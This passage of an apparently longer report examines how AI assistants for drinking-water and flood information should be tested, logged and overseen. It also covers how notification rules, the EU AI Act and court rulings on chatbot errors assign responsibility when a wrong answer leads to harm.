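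The order of work also affects how independent a human check is. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on bad advice when they must decide before seeing the machine's recommendation. For a chemical dose, the operator could enter a figure before the screen shows the assistant's 83.4 lb. If the operator entered 22 lb, the mismatch would prompt a check of both figures for a mix-up between gallons and liters. Showing the assistant's reasoning is a weaker safeguard, because explanations can increase over-reliance and tend to reduce it only when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone.

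A utility can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue. It blocks the planted errors from reaching users and tells the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors in a month, along with 15 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, reviewers catch about three-quarters of the errors they read, so there were probably about 20 real errors, of which about five got through.

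### ACQUIRE in a control room

ACQUIRE, a British assistant that drafts response plans for drinking-water incidents, is an example of how human checking can work among operators. The University of Sheffield developed it with two small companies, Mounce Hydrosmart and RBMTS. The Water Discovery Challenge's *ACQUIRE* lists £497,819 in funding and an expected completion date of May 2026.

Water companies in England and Wales must notify the Drinking Water Inspectorate of events that have affected or could affect the quality or sufficiency of supply. The Inspectorate received 586 such notifications in England in 2025. It evaluates companies' responses to the most significant events and publishes reports on what the companies did and how well it worked.

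*AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* (Mounce, Mounce and Boxall, 2025) describes an assistant that helps operators respond to incidents, developed from a prototype that matched a new incident to similar past ones. With the prototype, experts had to score each of the inspectorate's findings by hand, and few people outside research could use the interface. The team later built a database of more than 2,300 events from 14 years of reports and trained a model to do the scoring. In the current version, an operator describes an incident, such as a burst main, and the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draft a plan from actions that worked before. One sample plan has sixteen phases, starting with the immediate response. The source reports carry version labels, so an auditor can trace where a recommendation came from.

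A British water company used the assistant in its control room, and the developers collected three months of feedback. Inexperienced staff gained the most. During a storm, a less experienced incident manager faced treatment failures and power problems at the same time. The assistant showed the manager the main initial actions, and the team then discussed alternative water supplies, public communications and water testing. Experienced managers ran it in the background and compared its suggestions with their own first response. When they were planning a shutdown at a sewage works, it recommended things they might otherwise have overlooked. But it added little when experienced staff had already planned or started their response.

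The experienced managers formed their own answer first, which is roughly what the research on automation bias recommends. The newcomers gained most from the assistant, but they started from its plan and so were the least able to spot a mistake in it. A sensible rule would be for a senior colleague to approve the plan before a newcomer acts on it, though one may be hard to reach during a storm at night.

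The company also used the assistant's output to revise its paper response plans for burst mains and treatment-works incidents. Experts review these plans before release, so they have time to check each line. But a mistake they miss will stay in the paper plans after the company has corrected or switched off the software. Staff who later check the assistant against those plans will be comparing it with its own earlier output.

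Mounce and colleagues call the assistant reliable and trustworthy, but they give no error rate, response times, number of users or comparison with incidents that staff handled without it. Their evidence is users' comments, reported by the people who built the tool. Three months in one control room could hardly have produced an error rate, because all of England has only about 150 notified events in that time. In a better test, researchers would withhold the reports on a past year's events from the assistant, have it plan a response to each event, and ask experts to grade its plans and human ones without knowing which were which.

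### Testing before launch

The roughly 300 clean cases needed to rule out a 1% error rate follow from a general formula. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

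| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Wrong answers a day at that rate, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.5 |

A single failure increases the number of tests needed. With one error in n tests, the bound is about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 tests. Developers can't remove the failure from the count after fixing the fault, because the repaired assistant is a new version and the repair may have broken something else.

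Repeated questions about a single notice don't count as independent tests, so a utility that issues 12 notices a year would need 250 years to collect 3,000. It could borrow other utilities' past notices or invent some, which would test the code well, but these wouldn't include the mistakes its own staff make when they enter a notice in a hurry. A small utility therefore can't show that its rate of false reassurance is below 0.1% by testing on its own notices, and has to rely mainly on code that refuses to answer without a valid record.

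Logs of what users actually asked are the best source of test questions, because small differences in wording can change an answer, as the auditors of New York's business chatbot found. A utility without logs can start with transcripts from its phone line. An LLM can help sort the results, but automatic quality scores can't replace a person who knows the right answer.

The mix of questions has to include incidents. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 0.2% of routine questions and 5% of questions about an incident. If 1% of questions concern an incident, as on a quiet day, the overall rate is about 0.25%. During a burst main, when 60% might concern it, the rate is

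0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.1%.

The assistant hasn't changed, but it is now wrong about 12 times as often, and far more people are asking.

If staff will use or approve the assistant's answers, the utility should test the staff and the assistant together. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites randomized trials in which doctors working with an LLM did not automatically do better than the LLM alone. A utility therefore can't assume that human judgment will improve on the model's score.

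A clean test result also stops being valid when the model, the documents or the data feed changes. The supplier may force a change of model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues had used. A new annual report can introduce a table that the software misreads, and a renamed field in a feed can make every search return an empty list. Automated tests can recheck the fixed-format answers within minutes of any change, leaving people to grade the free text. Some of the questions should be new each time, because developers who keep tuning an assistant to the same 3,000 questions will eventually get a clean result that doesn't hold for real users' questions.

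### What to log, and when to withdraw the assistant

Investigators can't work out why an answer was wrong from its text alone. "No notice is in force" could come from a broken feed, the wrong address or a model that ignored the record. For each answer, the log should hold:

- the question, the time and the address that the software matched
- the version of the model, instructions and documents
- each tool call and its raw response, including empty ones
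- the passages retrieved, with their dates
- the answer as the user saw it, with any handover or later objection
- the reviewer's decision, and how long it took

Review time is worth logging because a reviewer who approves long answers in four seconds isn't reading them. Such logs also contain home addresses and sometimes health details, so the utility should limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule.

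User ratings are a poor way to detect problems because few users give them. In New York, 97% of questions received no rating. Checking random samples of answers works better but is slow. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 random answers a day and finds one error on average, and the utility investigates whenever there are four or more. Even if the error rate doesn't change, chance will trigger about seven investigations a year. If a bad update doubles the error rate to 2%, the daily chance of finding four or more errors is only about 14%, so the utility will take about a week on average to notice. By then the assistant will have given roughly 350 extra wrong answers.

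Serious errors therefore need triggers that don't wait for a pattern to emerge.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed false reassurance while a notice is in force | Replace all answers about water safety with a fixed message and contact the users whom the log identifies |
| The feed fails its test | Hand over every question about present conditions |
| Someone changes the model, documents or feed without testing | Restore the last tested version, or hand over |
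| Reviewers miss more planted errors than the utility's set limit | Stop counting live approval as a safeguard |
| The log stops recording | Stop generating answers about safety |

The utility should agree on these triggers before launch and name the person on each shift who can act on them, because staff may be tempted to explain away a single bad answer during an incident, particularly if the assistant is also reducing phone calls. Before restoring the service, staff should find the cause, add the failed case to the tests and rerun the full set. If nobody can find the cause, the assistant should use only approved text to answer safety questions.

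## What do existing rules on water notices, flood warnings and AI require?

A utility can choose how it tests its assistant, but the law sets what it must tell customers in an emergency and how quickly. In the United States, a chatbot's reply can't replace the official notice. The European Union's AI Act imposes few duties on chatbots that answer residents and many more on software that helps keep the water safe. The stricter duties don't begin until December 2027.

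### The 24-hour notice

The US federal rule *Public Notification of Drinking Water Violations* (eCFR) divides public notices into three tiers. A utility must issue a Tier 1 notice as soon as practical, and within 24 hours of learning about a problem that could seriously harm people after short exposure. Such problems include E. coli, too much nitrate, a major breakdown in treatment, and lead above the action level. The limit is 30 days for Tier 2 and a year for Tier 3.

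The deadline for a notice is counted from when the utility learns of the problem. In some cases of cloudy water, a utility that has not consulted its regulator within 24 hours gets another 24 hours to issue the notice. A notice can therefore meet the legal deadline and still come a day or more after the problem begins.

The federal rule sets no deadline for announcing that a Tier 1 problem is over. The utility must consult its regulator, usually a state agency, which can require repeat notices and decide how long posted notices stay up. The answer to "Has the notice ended?" therefore depends on local practice, which makes it harder to build one assistant for many utilities.

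Only some urgent (Tier 1) notices tell people to boil their water. Boiling concentrates nitrate because some of the water evaporates and the nitrate stays behind. An assistant that treats every Tier 1 notice as a boil-water notice could lead a parent to mix formula with boiled water that has a higher nitrate concentration than the tap water.

### Can a chatbot's paraphrase count as notice?

A utility must issue a Tier 1 notice in a way "reasonably calculated to reach all persons served". It must use broadcast media, posters in conspicuous places, hand delivery or another method that its regulator has approved in writing. Chatbots aren't listed, and though a regulator could approve one as an extra channel, a chatbot that waits for questions reaches only the people who ask.

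The required content is another obstacle, because each notice must cover ten points, including what happened and when, who is most at risk, whether to use other water, what the utility is doing about the problem and when it expects to fix it. The notice must also give a contact and, where applicable, ask readers to pass it on to people who may not have received it, such as tenants and nursing home residents. An assistant that answers "Can I drink it?" with "No, boil it for one minute first" covers perhaps one of the ten points.

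The rule also prescribes some of the wording. For nitrate above the limit, the notice must include the warning that infants under six months "could become seriously ill and, if untreated, may die". An assistant told to write like a caring neighbor might turn that into "high nitrate isn't good for babies", which is true but omits the age limit and the danger of death. The prescribed text on lead begins "There is no safe level of lead in drinking water", so an assistant that calls a result below the action level "safe" contradicts text that its own utility may have to print.

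The rule bars language in the notice itself that "nullifies the purpose of the notice". It doesn't mention chatbots or AI, so it is unclear whether a regulator could apply it to a reassuring chatbot reply on the same website. The utility can't transfer its duty to someone else. Even when the state issues a notice on a utility's behalf, the utility remains responsible for meeting the requirements, and a software supplier has much less standing than the state to relieve it of them.

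A utility can safely use an assistant to point people to a notice the utility has already issued properly. The assistant should show the prescribed health warning word for word.

### The annual water-quality report

eCFR's *Content of the reports* sets out what the annual report must contain, and several of the requirements help an assistant. Limits must appear as numbers of at least 1, so arsenic's 0.010 mg/L becomes 10 parts per billion, and the health goal has to use the same unit. For lead, the report gives the range of tap results and the number of sites above the action level as well as the 90th percentile. Software that reads all of these can report the worst tap result as well as whether the town passed.

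Other requirements can lead software to make mistakes. If a utility is allowed to test for a contaminant less than once a year, its report can use results up to five years old, as long as it dates them. A utility with several separate supplies should give figures for each, so an assistant can find the right utility's report and still read the column for the wrong supply.

Utilities must comply with EPA's revised rule on Consumer Confidence Reports, which cover drinking water quality, from January 1, 2027, and the first reports it affects are due on July 1 (AWWA's *EPA issues revised requirements for Consumer Confidence Reports*, 2024). Each report will open with a summary of violations, which should be in plain language (eCFR's *Summary of report contents*). Utilities serving more than 10,000 people will have to send reports twice a year (EPA's *Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*).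 Some of the second reports must include an update on the first half of the year, which an assistant will miss if it loads a new report only every summer.

While revising the rule, EPA considered an explicit ban on false or misleading statements, according to its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024). The draft had suggested that calling water "safe" might mislead people with weak immune systems. Many commenters objected that the ban would violate the First Amendment and make utilities afraid to reassure anyone. EPA dropped it, partly because the existing rule already requires accurate reports and bars additions that detract from their purpose.

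EPA gave an example of a true statement that could mislead: "Your drinking water contains no lead when it leaves our treatment plant." The statement leaves out lead from pipes beyond the plant. An assistant could easily produce this sentence, and it would score well on faithfulness if the retrieved page contained the same claim. But the rule governs the report, not conversations about it, so it might not apply if an assistant made the same statement in a chat.

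EPA also decided to keep much of the mandatory wording, because it makes reports consistent and saves regulators from checking each utility's version. Utilities can write some explanations in their own words, but often only with the regulator's approval. Regulators could not approve every explanation an assistant gives, because it writes a new one for each user.

EPA's national database of violations is a poor substitute for the reports as a source for an assistant, because a violation's absence from the database is weak evidence that none occurred. An internal analysis in 2009 found that the database's records of health-based violations were only 61% accurate, and its records of monitoring violations as little as 21% accurate. The figures are old, but EPA cited them in 2024 as a reason to make states submit their underlying test data every year.

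### Notices in Britain and the EU

The EU's drinking-water directive requires member states to ensure that affected consumers learn of a potential danger to health as soon as possible, though it sets no 24-hour limit. Consumers must also get updated advice and be told when the danger has passed. The US federal rule lacks that last duty, which should give an assistant in an EU country a dated announcement to look for. Customers must also receive basic information on water quality and price at least once a year without asking for it, so a chatbot can't be the only channel.

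In England, the Water Supply (Water Quality) Regulations 2016 require water companies to tell local and health authorities as soon as possible about events likely to pose a significant health risk. Companies have a separate duty to notify the Drinking Water Inspectorate. They normally decide on a boil-water notice together with health officials, who may know about vulnerable people that an assistant has no record of. Companies must also give formal notice of a hosepipe ban in local newspapers and on their websites before it begins. A chatbot can repeat the terms of a ban but can't impose, extend or lift one.

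### Who may issue a flood warning?

| Place | Who issues flood warnings | Main levels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Weather Service | Flood watch, flood warning |
| England | Environment Agency | Flood alert, flood warning, severe flood warning |
| France | The state, through its Vigicrues service | Green, yellow, orange, red |

Natural Resources Wales and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency issue flood warnings for Wales and Scotland. In France, mayors pass warnings on to residents. The Vigicrues map covers only the main monitored rivers, so an assistant mustn't report a stream that isn't on the map as "green".

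A flood warning isn't an order to leave. In the United States, state or local officials order evacuations, so an assistant connected only to the National Weather Service can't tell a resident whether an evacuation order is in force.

A chatbot's restatement has no official status in any of these countries. Anyone can reuse the Environment Agency's flood data under an open license, but the license does not let them suggest that they have official status. Each warning level has a set meaning. In England, an assistant that rewrites a "flood warning" as a "flood alert" lowers the message from "act now" to "be prepared".

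US law makes it a crime to knowingly publish a counterfeit forecast or warning and attribute it to the government's weather service. Because of the word "knowingly", the law fits a person who uses a chatbot to forge a warning much better than it fits a hallucination. For example, Grok generated a false statement that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled its warning for Hawaii, but nobody appears to have intended the falsehood.

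### Is a utility's assistant "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. The European Commission explains that if such a component fails, it could endanger lives and disrupt society. Its example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing center. The Act's introduction also mentions systems that monitor water pressure.

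McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category "a narrow gateway", because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) a system must meet several conditions at once. First, it must be intended for use as a safety component. EU lawmakers revised the definition of that term this summer. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks. The amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers components whose failure endangers people's health or property.

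| Assistant | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about bills and the annual report | Not high-risk | It plays no part in running the supply |
| Tells residents whether a notice is in force | Probably not high-risk | It informs people but doesn't operate the supply |
| Recommends settings to save chemicals | Unclear | Its purpose is economy, but a wrong setting could endanger health |
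| Recommends disinfectant doses to keep the water safe | Probably high-risk | Its purpose is to prevent illness |

The second row is the most debatable. The category covers only managing and operating the supply, and answering residents' questions is neither. The part of the definition about failure might still seem to apply, because false reassurance during a boil-water notice can make people ill. The classification would change if the same software also decided when to issue a notice.

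A dosing assistant is a stronger case, because mixing up units could leave microbes alive. Its supplier might argue that the operator makes the final decision, and the Act does exempt systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work and pose no significant risk. That exemption would probably cover software that finds old incident reports for an engineer. A recommended dose that an operator can copy straight into the pump settings is much harder to describe as preparatory work.

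Whether an assistant counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose, but a utility can change that purpose. A utility that adopts a general-purpose assistant as its official adviser on disinfection may take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers who put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, so an American company selling to Ireland's national water company would have to comply.

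High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, keep logs, achieve suitable accuracy and design for human oversight. Under the Act, overseers must be able to guard against automation bias. None of these duties apply to a chatbot that answers residents unless it is high-risk, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy for it. The law is therefore stricter for systems used by trained operators than for chatbots whose answers residents read on their own.

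Flood assistants mostly fall outside the water-supply category, because warning people about a river isn't supplying water. An assistant that ranked emergency calls or helped dispatch rescuers could be high-risk under a different category.

### Which dates did the EU postpone?

The amendments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

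| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
| Meet the rules for high-risk systems in water supply | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date for the high-risk rules. The law firm Cobalt stresses that the EU did not postpone the duty to tell people about AI. The extra time for marking existing systems, described in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), ended on December 2. A utility's chatbot in the EU must therefore meet both transparency duties now.

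The provider must design the assistant so that users know from the first exchange that it is AI, unless this is already obvious. A plain label at the top of the chat should be enough. A utility that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception gives utilities a legal as well as a practical reason to have staff approve AI-drafted notices.

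None of these requirements helps a user judge whether an answer is right, since a notice such as "You are chatting with an AI" appears above correct answers and false all-clears alike.

### Public bodies, US states and sector guidance

Britain has relied mainly on existing regulators instead of passing a general AI law. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and many of the public bodies attached to them, to publish a record of certain AI tools, including those that deal directly with the public. The Environment Agency would have to publish a record for a flood chatbot, but England's water companies would not have to for theirs because they are private.

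US states have different rules on disclosing AI use. California passed a law in 2024 that requires state agencies to label AI-generated communications about government services and explain how to reach a human employee. Instructions for reaching a person would be valuable during a boil-water notice, but the law doesn't cover local water districts. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. Maine bars businesses from letting customers mistake a chatbot for a person. The Utah and Maine laws concern commerce, so they fit an investor-owned utility better than a city water department.

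Utilities can use some of the advice for local governments in UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites*. It suggests trying the chatbots a supplier has already built for other governments, asking the same question several times, and checking what happens when the website doesn't hold the answer. It also recommends telling users to confirm answers with an employee before acting, though this is little help when the office is closed.

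The most relevant guidance for treatment plants comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US agency CISA and partners in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls industrial plants such as waterworks. The agencies advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions in these systems. The principles aren't binding, but they apply to the kind of dosing assistant that the AI Act won't regulate as high-risk for another year and that no equivalent US federal law covers.

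## Who is answerable when a wrong answer affects a decision?

An organization that puts an assistant on its own website generally has to answer for what the assistant tells people. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have taken that view, though their cases involved an airline fare and doctors' titles, not injuries. Someone harmed by a wrong answer about water could still get no compensation if the answer left no record, the loss was purely financial, or the law protects the public body involved. An accountability gap exists when wrong advice causes harm and no party has to explain, correct or compensate for it.

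### Explaining, correcting, being punished and paying

A party can be accountable by explaining what went wrong, correcting it, suffering a penalty, or paying the person harmed, but one of these does not guarantee the others. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. But the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel.

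According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an employee admitted the following February, within three months of the chatbot's answer, that its words were misleading, and noted the problem so that the airline could fix it. Moffatt received no money until the tribunal ordered payment a year later, and the tribunal imposed no penalty.

### Who controls the answer?

| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
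|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and general safeguards | How often the model errs in tests, but not which notices are in force |
| Vendor of the assistant | Instructions, document search, link to the notice feed | Whether a search failed or came back empty |
| Utility or agency | Its notices, the launch and the off switch | The present state of the supply |
| Data provider | The map, gauge or feed | Outages and late corrections, but rarely who relies on the data |
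| Reviewing employee | Approval of a draft, if the utility gives that authority | The draft and whatever sources the screen shows |
| User | The question and what to do next | Their address, their health and any official card on the door |

With ChatGPT or a Google summary, one company fills the first two roles and the utility is at most a source of data. A small utility that buys a ready-made assistant may control little more than its own notices and whether the assistant stays on, but residents will see only the utility's name.

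### A resident drinks contaminated water

Suppose a boil-water notice runs from Monday to Thursday. On Tuesday evening a resident asks the utility's assistant whether the notice has ended, and the assistant answers "Yes". She stops boiling her water and falls ill on Friday.

She has to show that the notice still covered her address on Tuesday. A dated archive of notices and maps would prove this, unless the utility deletes notices once they end. She also has to prove what the assistant told her. Moffatt had a screenshot, but if she doesn't, she has to rely on the utility's log, which is also the best evidence of why the answer was wrong.

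| What the log shows | Where the error arose | Who can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The feed returned "in force" but the answer was "ended" | The model misreported the record | Vendor and developer |
| The feed returned an empty list | The software treated missing data as good news | Vendor, and the utility that accepted the design |
| The feed listed the wrong streets | Someone drew the wrong boundary | Utility or data provider |
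| An employee approved a wrong draft | Review failed | The utility, which set the workload and chose what the employee could see |
| There is no log | Unknown | Probably nobody |

The resident must also show that the answer changed what she did. If she had typed "I've been boiling since Monday, can I stop?", the log would help her show this. If she had found a card from the utility on her door that evening, the utility could argue that she should have trusted the card.

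The link between the water and her illness may be the hardest part to prove. Civil courts usually ask whether a cause is more likely than not. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of people get a stomach illness in an ordinary week and 3% of those who drink this water do. Two of every three drinkers who fall ill would have been ill anyway, so the chance that the water caused her illness is

(3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 33%.

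If 5% of drinkers fell ill, the chance would be (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 60%. The statistics alone are enough only if the water more than doubles the risk. A laboratory match between microbes from her body and the water would be much stronger evidence, but it would be possible only if she saw a doctor and the utility kept its samples.

### An official uses an invented figure

Suppose a county planner asks a general-purpose assistant how high a river will rise, and it gives a made-up figure of 17.2 feet. The official forecast is 19.5 feet, and the county's plan calls for evacuation at 18 feet. The planner copies 17.2 into a briefing, the emergency director decides against evacuation, and people are still at home when their homes flood.

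These residents never saw the assistant's answer, so they have no screenshot and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The weather service's archived forecast would prove that the figure was false, and the briefing would prove that the director received it. Only the planner's chat history would show where the figure came from, and that history may be in a personal account. The director's decision log matters too, because it may record other reasons for holding back. If full shelters were one of them, the false figure may not have changed the outcome.

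If officials ban outdoor watering because of an invented reservoir level, a landscaping firm might lose $20,000 in business without anyone being hurt. English judges can sometimes cancel a public decision that rests on a clear mistake of fact, but cancelling it would not compensate the firm.

### What have courts decided so far?

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer. It understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that argument. The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

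Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It had also relied on its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but never supplied the text. A utility whose tariff limits its liability might defend itself more successfully if it supplied the text.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a small-claims ruling, and the UNC School of Government notes that it sets no precedent in the United States. In an email to fellow legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* doubted that a small-claims court would set the rules on corporate liability for AI.

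In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result and explained its reasoning much more fully. The judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, concerns a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace how it reached an answer, and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own texts, which did not contain the error.

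The court rejected these arguments. The company had stopped the error after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as evidence that it had enough control. They also said the company should have foreseen such an obvious question before launch. A utility would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen the question "Has the notice ended?" The court banned the false claims and allowed an appeal. The case involved no injured patient to compensate. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports no known similar US decision as of June.

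AI search summaries raise a different problem, because the company that runs the search engine doesn't run the water supply. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for a summary that wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the false claims appeared in none of the linked sources. Suing those websites was therefore not an option, and the court reasoned that there would be no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible. The same reasoning would apply to a summary that wrongly reports the end of a boil-water notice while the utility's page still lists it. Google has said it will appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

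But the Munich publishers sued over damage to their reputation, not because they had believed the summary. A Hamburg ruling on Grok, described in OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), also concerned a falsehood about the claimant. The same is true of a US defamation suit against Google, which a court refused to dismiss in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Of these cases, only *Moffatt* led to compensation for someone who had relied on a chatbot.

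The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a more lenient view of developers in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a user whose chatbot gave him false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company. The company had used common safeguards and displayed clear warnings, and the user had suffered no actual loss. The court added that services in fields involving life safety must meet a higher standard, which might apply to advice on contaminated water.

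Claims that a chatbot's answer led to bodily injury are still largely untested in court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

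### Injury, financial loss and making matters worse

English law makes it easier to recover compensation for an injury than for a purely financial loss. Someone who loses only money through a careless statement usually has to show that the speaker took on responsibility to them for the statement and that they reasonably relied on it. A household that asks its own water company about a hosepipe ban might be able to show both. The landscaping firm probably couldn't, because nobody made the statement to it.

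The closest English case on injury is *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital trust had breached its duty not to give patients misleading information of this kind. A utility's assistant that answers "Can I drink it yet?" is in much the same position as that receptionist.

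A public body's liability depends largely on whether it made matters worse or just failed to help. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police attended a crash on an icy road, then took away their warning sign and left, and a driver died there soon afterward. The claim against the police failed because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. But the Supreme Court accepted that a public body can be liable if it should know that its actions are stopping someone else from protecting the victim.

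An assistant that fails to mention a flood warning may create no liability, but one that persuades a resident not to leave could, even if both answers come from the same missing data.

Data providers are further removed from the harm. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), British geologists had tested wells in Bangladesh without checking for arsenic, and a man who had drunk contaminated water sued. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim because the geologists had no control over his water supply and were not closely enough connected to him.

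### US immunities

The US government has unusually broad protection from liability for floods. A 1928 law, reproduced by GovInfo, rules out liability "of any kind" for damage from floods or flood waters. In the Eighth Circuit's *National Mfg. Co. v. United States* (1954), property owners blamed careless forecasts of the Kansas River for their losses, but the government won.

In 1986 the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Powell, that the immunity also covers personal injuries, even when officials negligently failed to warn people of dangers at federal flood-control projects, as Lexplug's *United States v. James* explains. The Court narrowed the test in 2001, so judges must now consider what kind of water did the damage, not just whether it passed through a flood project.

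The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but a separate exception that applies outside floods excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. The Supreme Court has applied this exception to careless statements as well as deliberate ones, so it might well cover a claim over a false figure from a federal agency's assistant.

Neither rule protects a city utility, a software vendor or OpenAI. Whether a local body is immune depends on state law. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government, the result could depend on whether a court regards the chatbot as a governmental or a commercial ("proprietary") activity, and on whether the local government has waived its immunity by buying insurance. The county in the evacuation example could probably claim some immunity, because many states protect officials' judgments about public safety.

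### What does a disclaimer change?

A disclaimer works better against claims for financial loss than against claims for injury. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) established that English law can impose liability for careless statements that cause financial loss, but the bank in that case was not liable because it had given its credit reference "without responsibility". Under a 1977 law, however, UK businesses and public authorities can't use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and they can exclude liability for other losses only where that is reasonable.

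Courts disagree about the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. The Hamm judges found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer errors. The Munich court noted that Google's summaries would lose much of their usefulness if users had to check every link. It also observed that the disputed summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might therefore have helped Google, as clear warnings helped the defendant in Hangzhou.

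In its water chatbot's warning, Arizona State University also states that the answers are not its official policy positions. This might stop someone from treating a reply as an official commitment, but it would do little to settle who pays if following the reply made that person ill.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and explicitly treats software and AI systems as products. Under the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Countries must write the directive into national law, but four months before the deadline only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Northern Ireland must also implement it, according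 to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

| Loss after a wrong answer | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A stomach infection | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A medically recognized psychological injury | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Flood damage to a family's car | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Flood damage to equipment used only for business | No |
| A landscaping firm's lost sales | No |

It is unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. The directive excludes "information" from its definition of a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's top court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product for having printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A vendor could argue that "the notice has ended" is just bad information, like the newspaper's advice. The resident could reply that the software was at fault because it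 generated the sentence after mishandling an empty feed. National courts have yet to decide, but the resident's argument seems stronger, particularly because the directive keeps manufacturers liable for harm from products that they design to be able to behave unexpectedly.

The directive also treats water as a product, so the resident might have a claim over the contaminated water itself, whatever the assistant told her. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe under the directive, though a court would probably consider whether she had ignored a boil-water notice.

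The new rules on evidence may help her most. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it unless the company disproves it.

### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

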